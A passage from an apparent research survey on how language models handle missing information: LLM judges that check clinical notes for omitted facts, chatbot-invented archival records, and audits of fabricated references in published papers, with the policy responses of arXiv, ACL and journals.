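2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious each omission would be.
3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also found a single-call prompt for the same procedure, but it worked only when the model had room to reason at length.

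| Method | Omissions ranked correctly | Added or altered facts ranked correctly | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step system | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call catches more omissions at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it gives only a score. The four-step system identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for. It checks only whether the expected facts are present, so it is weak at detecting invented content and should be used with an ordinary judge.

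A further experiment separated the effect of having the list of facts from the effect of checking each one. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. With the list, but still giving one overall score, it reached 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts. Averaging those verdicts into one number would lose much of that gain, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average.

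Even the better method misses almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. In 57 cases, a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The four-step system caught none of these and the single call caught four. Some readers would not count them as omissions, although a doctor who checks only the relevant heading would miss the fact.

The test may favour the four-step system, because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts. A simpler fact-checking method with its own prompts ranked omissions about as well, which reduces this concern. Fox and colleagues also build commercial evaluation tools, and independent clinicians haven't confirmed that the planted omissions are the ones that matter in practice.

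Error rates changed when both methods were run on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single call flagged 85% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44% of those in which reviewers found no fault. Real notes leave out many small things, so anyone using the method would have to set a new threshold using their own notes.

### How physicians compare

Fox and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. People may therefore miss omissions as often as a good automated method does, but they may not share the judges' large gap between how often they catch omissions and how often they catch other errors. The comparison is indirect, because Fox and colleagues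 did not test physicians on their own benchmark.

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and those physicians didn't have a source document to check against. Other published detection rates for people reach 92% on easier tasks.

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict. The physician sided with the four-step system every time. But the physician was one of the study's authors, and ten selected disagreements can't show how accurate either method is overall.

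### Records an archive does not hold

A transcript shows which facts a note should contain. No list exists of everything an archive might hold, so a user who gets a reference from a chatbot may ask an archivist to look for something that never existed.

In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. In the *Scientific American* article *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano gives the *Journal of International Relief* as an example of a journal that doesn't exist.

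Vergano also reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT generated about 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those questions contain invented references, so the figure doesn't measure how common such references are. It also comes from a single library, and staff can't always tell who or what wrote an email.

Checking these requests takes time even for published work. The Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes a search for a journal article supposedly from the 1970s. Librarians searched the journal's print and digital versions, online indexes, the article database JSTOR and the library catalogue WorldCat. One then read the endnotes of the author's other books while a colleague checked printed bibliographies.

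A journal article has a definite place. If a reference gives a volume and page numbers, a librarian can open that volume and check whether a different article is on those pages. Libraries also hold many copies of most journals, and if the article exists, other authors may have cited it.

A record such as a letter or a page of a ship's log may exist in only one copy. Archives often describe a whole box or folder in a single catalogue entry, so the record may not be listed individually. Someone may also have misfiled it, catalogued it under another name or moved it to a different institution. To show that it doesn't exist, an archivist would have to search every place it could be. Sarah Falls, who leads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

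Made-up references also create a problem of trust. The ICRC told users that when it cannot find a reference, this does not mean it is withholding information. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made up the reference.

### Whether a model can report that nothing exists

Models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon often decline to answer, so the further claim in the ICRC's notice, that chatbots always produce an answer and "cannot indicate that no information exists", is wrong if taken literally. In a rerun of the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, declined about 76% of the questions it should have declined in one of the sets.

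A model answering from memory can say that it doesn't know of a letter, but it has no authority to say that the archive doesn't hold one, because it has no copy of the catalogue. The ICRC's advice therefore applies whether a model declines to answer or invents a reference, and the user still has to consult the catalogue or ask an archivist.

The notice is more accurate as a description of what models tend to do. Like the reasoning models on AbstentionBench, models in several newer experiments detected that information was missing and still gave definite answers. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave nine models a blank picture and a question about its contents. Classifiers could tell from the activations in every layer that the picture was missing, yet the share of made-up answers ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across models. With a range that wide, "chatbots cannot say" is a poor summary of even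 this one failure.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that when either a picture or its accompanying text was withheld, ten models usually claimed to have enough information. The study attributes this to a habit of making that claim rather than to the lack of an internal signal that something is missing. Training can change such habits somewhat. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made two open models better at recognising that a question lacked necessary information and at declining to answer it, though they still recognised the problem more often than they declined.

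In these experiments, the information is missing from the prompt, so a model can detect the gap by reading the prompt. The experiments can't show how well a model would report that a catalogue search had found nothing.

### Studies missing from a literature

To notice that nobody has studied a question, a model must first be able to find the studies that do exist. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reports an early test of this ability. The researchers started with 11 systematic reviews of rotator cuff (shoulder) injuries. A systematic review is based on a search for every study that meets stated criteria. They gave three chatbots the same criteria and compared the chatbots' results with the 109 studies in the reviews.

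| Model | Share of the reviews' studies found | Share of its references that were in the reviews | Share of its references that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.9% | 9.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Bard | 0% | 0% | 91.4% |

Besides inventing references, GPT-4 missed about 86% of the relevant studies. More than half of its references were to real papers that the reviews hadn't included. Checking that every reference exists would not have revealed the missing studies.

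These models are several generations old, and newer systems search databases and read papers before they answer. The research institute Ai2 tests such agents on AstaBench, a collection of scientific tasks. Its *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first with an overall score of 58.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 52.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49.6%. The overall score doesn't measure the share of relevant papers that an agent finds. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with systematic reviews and prevent the agents from copying the reviews' reference lists.

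Finding studies is also easier than naming research gaps. A model can propose a gap by combining two topics that rarely appear together, but the proposal is correct only if no study covers the combination, and useful only if the question is worth asking. A test could give a model only the papers published before a certain date, ask it for gaps, and have experts check them against the earlier and later literature. Neither the rotator cuff test nor AstaBench's overall score measures the ability to name gaps.

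The clinical experiment suggests why noticing what is missing would be difficult. Checking facts one by one works because the transcript supplies the facts to check. Fox and colleagues cite a related study by Wenhui Chen and others, who found that a reviewing model can question only the candidates it can name. When a user asks what a bibliography lacks, the model has to supply the candidates itself. The task is more manageable if the user first lists the topics, methods and periods the bibliography should cover and then asks about each, though topics missing from that list will still go unnoticed.

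### What an empty search result shows

A search that finds nothing is good evidence of absence only if it would probably have found the work had it existed. Let $p$ be the chance, before searching, that the work exists, and $c$ the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search never returns a false match, then

$$\Pr(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

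Suppose the work is as likely to exist as not, so $p$ is 0.5:

| Chance that the search would find it | Chance that it exists after an empty result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 43% | 36% |
| 14% | 46% |

The last row sets $c$ to roughly the share of studies that GPT-4 found in the rotator cuff test. With a search that poor, finding nothing lowers the chance that the work exists by only four percentage points. A user who doesn't know $c$ can't tell which row applies.

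The chance of finding a given relevant paper, $c$, depends on several steps. If a database covers 90% of the relevant journals, the model's query matches 60% of the relevant papers in it, and the model picks out 80% of those from the results, then $c$ is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. The user may see only the statement that there are no studies on the subject.

A claimed research gap is slightly easier to test, because a search wrongly confirms the gap only if it misses every relevant study. But if three studies exist and the search has an independent 14% chance of finding each, it will miss all three about 64% of the time. The true figure may be higher, since a search that misses one study tends to miss others that use the same unusual term.

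A user can estimate $c$ by searching for works already known to exist. If the same search finds 18 of 20 known studies on related questions, an empty result is much stronger evidence that no such work exists than if it finds five. The estimate will probably be too high for obscure works, because known studies are easier to find.

Models don't always make this allowance for incomplete records. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that a later document had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs they also saw an entry from a list of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the links. For 24 replaced standards with a deleted link, the entry wrongly gave the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated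 citations each model caught:

| Model | Documents alone | Documents and incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the extra information. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem, so a false statement can't be the whole explanation. The models treated the lack of an entry as evidence that no replacement existed, even though their documents suggested otherwise.

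Warning the models that the list might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement could be chance. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which models mistook a document that only updated an older one for its replacement. The test covered one collection of documents and only 24 deleted links. A user can easily give the same kind of warning by telling the model what the database covers and what it may leave out.

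## Invented references in published papers

When a search for a cited work finds nothing, researchers who audit published papers also have to judge whether the work exists, but they do this for millions of references. Several audits from 2026 found that invented references have become more common since people began writing papers with chat models. Their estimates of how common these references are vary widely.

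### The Lancet audit

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles. The researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
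|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The program used the PubMed identifier attached to each reference to fetch a record, then compared that record with the details in the paper. If the two didn't match, software filtered out formatting errors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out cases such as shortened titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining titles. It classified a reference as having the wrong identifier if it found the work, and as invented if it found nothing.

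Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts, and its precision was 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms. The check did not measure how many invented references the program missed, and that number may be far larger. The program skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that publishers and the archive, rather than authors, add most of these identifiers. If so, invented references would often lack an identifier because they match no real record, and the audit would miss them.

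Most of the affected papers had one or two invented references, but 246 had three or more, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the program checked were invented, with real urologists listed as authors. The rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because doctors use reviews to learn what the evidence says.

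### An estimate from 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. They estimated the number of invented references from the rise in references that they couldn't find, rather than deciding whether each one was invented.

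The researchers first looked up each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove items such as websites and to correct titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real works stay unmatched because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. Their share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. In simplified form, with $N$ references, a share $u$ unmatched now and a share $u_0$ unmatched before,

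$$\text{invented references} \approx N\,(u - u_0)$$

Suppose 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023, and 0.8% of a million are unmatched now. The method would estimate that 3,000 of the 8,000 unmatched references are invented, but it can't identify which ones.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

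Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this estimate. On arXiv, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the researchers' interpretation without proving it. The method can also miss invented references that other authors copy, because it treats a work as real if several papers cite the same title.

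The estimate for PubMed Central alone in August 2025 is 8,140 invented references, about twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years of papers. Both audits used the same archive, so most of this difference must come from their methods. The Lancet figure is better evidence that particular references are invented, but it is probably a large undercount.

### Who gets the credit

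Zhao and colleagues also examined the authors named in arXiv's unmatched references, giving more weight to references that were more likely to be invented. These names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's publication record. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in real references from the same month and field. Men's names were also 6.4 percentage points more common, though Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive.

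The real references in the same papers also skewed towards prominent authors. Models may therefore shift credit towards well-known researchers even when every work they suggest is real.

People who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on such papers had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones.

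### Counts at computing conferences

In two audits of conference papers, software flagged suspect references and people then checked whether the works existed. In the GhostCite study, Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged a reference if it found no title at least 90% similar. After 16 research assistants spent a month checking the flagged references, the team classed 739 references in 604 papers (1.07% of the papers) as invalid. Of these references, 603 were untraceable and 136 cited real works with wrong details.

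The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models can't have caused all of these errors, because the rate was already between 0.76% and 0.98% in the earlier years, some of which precede ChatGPT.

To estimate how many invalid references the software had missed, the researchers checked 400 that it had passed and found no invalid ones. But that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,500 references in a collection of this size.

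*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The researchers found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. They stopped checking a paper once they found one invented reference, so they counted papers rather than references. They also counted a reference as invented if it resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, which other audits might class as a metadata error.

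### Where false alarms come from

Most references that software flags turn out to be real or too uncertain to call invented. The table also includes an audit of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed a reference as invented only with verifiable evidence.

| Audit | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 (29%) |
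| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 (10%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 (6%) |

A real reference can fail to match a database record because software misread the PDF or the database lacks an obscure work. Authors also cite web pages and software, which scholarly databases often don't list, and a work's title may change between preprint and publication. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Several lacked an identifier or used the title of another version.

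One flagged reference is weak evidence that a paper contains an invented reference, but several are much stronger evidence. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 5% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of papers with four or more.

Even a confirmed error may not come directly from a chatbot, because authors can copy wrong references from websites. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for the "AugMix" paper in 16 papers and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for an ACL 2024 paper that doesn't exist.

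### Why the rates are lower than in laboratory tests

When models write references from memory, they often invent between a tenth and nearly all of them, while the audits of published papers find rates of around 2% or less. These figures measure different things, because in a laboratory test a model writes every reference and nobody removes the bad ones. In a published paper, people supplied many of the references, and an author, reviewer or editor may have deleted some of the invented ones.

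Suppose models write a share $m$ of all references, invent a share $r$ of those, and people remove a share $k$ of the inventions. Then

$$\text{published rate} = m \times r \times (1-k)$$

If models write 5% of references and invent 30% of those, and people catch 80% of the inventions, then 0.3% of published references are invented. The result is the same if models write 1.5% of references, invent the same share, and people catch a third of the inventions. A low rate of invented references in published papers therefore doesn't show that models have become accurate or that authors check carefully.

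The denominators also differ. If 0.3% of references are invented and each paper has 40 references, about 11% of papers will contain an invented reference when the invented references are spread randomly across papers, but only 1.2% will when they come in groups of ten. Laboratory studies may instead report the share of a model's responses that contain an invented reference.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers about how they check references and excluded three who gave contradictory answers. Of the remaining 94, about 41% said they copy reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17% said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. The sample is small and people may exaggerate their diligence, so we can't get a value for $k$ from these percentages, but they make it plausible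 that many invented references survive checking.

### What a published reference can't reveal

A reference list doesn't record which model an author used, whether it could search, or what the author asked for. The published paper would look the same whether the chatbot stated 95% confidence in a reference or warned the author to check it. Audits of published papers therefore can't measure calibration unless researchers also have the original conversations.

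Audits also can't establish that a model caused a particular error. Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet researchers list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as other possible causes. Tay attributes almost all invented references to general-purpose chatbots rather than academic search tools. This is plausible because academic search tools can reject any citation that isn't among the papers they retrieved, but the audits don't test Tay's claim.

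The timing of the increase is only weak evidence of its cause. Both large audits place the sharpest rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Journals' publication delay of 100 to 200 days, which the Lancet researchers point to, can't be the main reason for this lag, because the increase came at the same time on preprint servers, which have no such delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools, which search the web and write citations automatically, may have contributed.

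### New rules in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references, that they didn't check a model's output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich of arXiv said that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's paper before the author could post it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a more flexible rule to CERN Courier (2026). Banned authors can ask for reinstatement, and only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers.

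In October, arXiv also limited how often authors can submit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the total still rose to about 42,000 in the limit's first month. The limit may give moderators more time per paper if it eventually slows submissions, but it doesn't involve checking references.

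The organisers of ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after software flagged references and experts confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. ACL treats such references as an ethics violation whether a person or a model wrote them. Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties because authors may copy errors from databases in good faith. EMNLP arranged for software to check every reference in every submission and for senior reviewers to confirm the results, according to GPTZero, which supplies the software.

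Journals have been slower to act on papers already in print. When the Lancet researchers finished their audit in February, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, Retraction Watch reports. Taylor & Francis said it returns manuscripts to their authors if they contain suspect references, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of suspect references. PLOS said it was exploring automatic screening.

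People also disagree about when journals should retract a published paper with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former journal editors, want journals to retract any such paper. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, would retract a paper if its conclusions depend on invented references and correct it if the references are incidental. Retracting every such paper would be a stronger deterrent, but it could remove sound results because of one careless citation.

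### Whether checks work

Ordinary screening stops only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, although moderators weren't asked to check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Dedicated software catches more, but people still need to check what it flags. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 faulty ones. These results support using ACL's two-stage procedure rather than rejecting papers based on a program's output alone.

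Whether the new penalties deter authors is still unknown, because the data in both large audits end before arXiv announced its ban. Invented references may also become harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. A checker that accepts such an entry as proof that the work exists will approve an invented reference.
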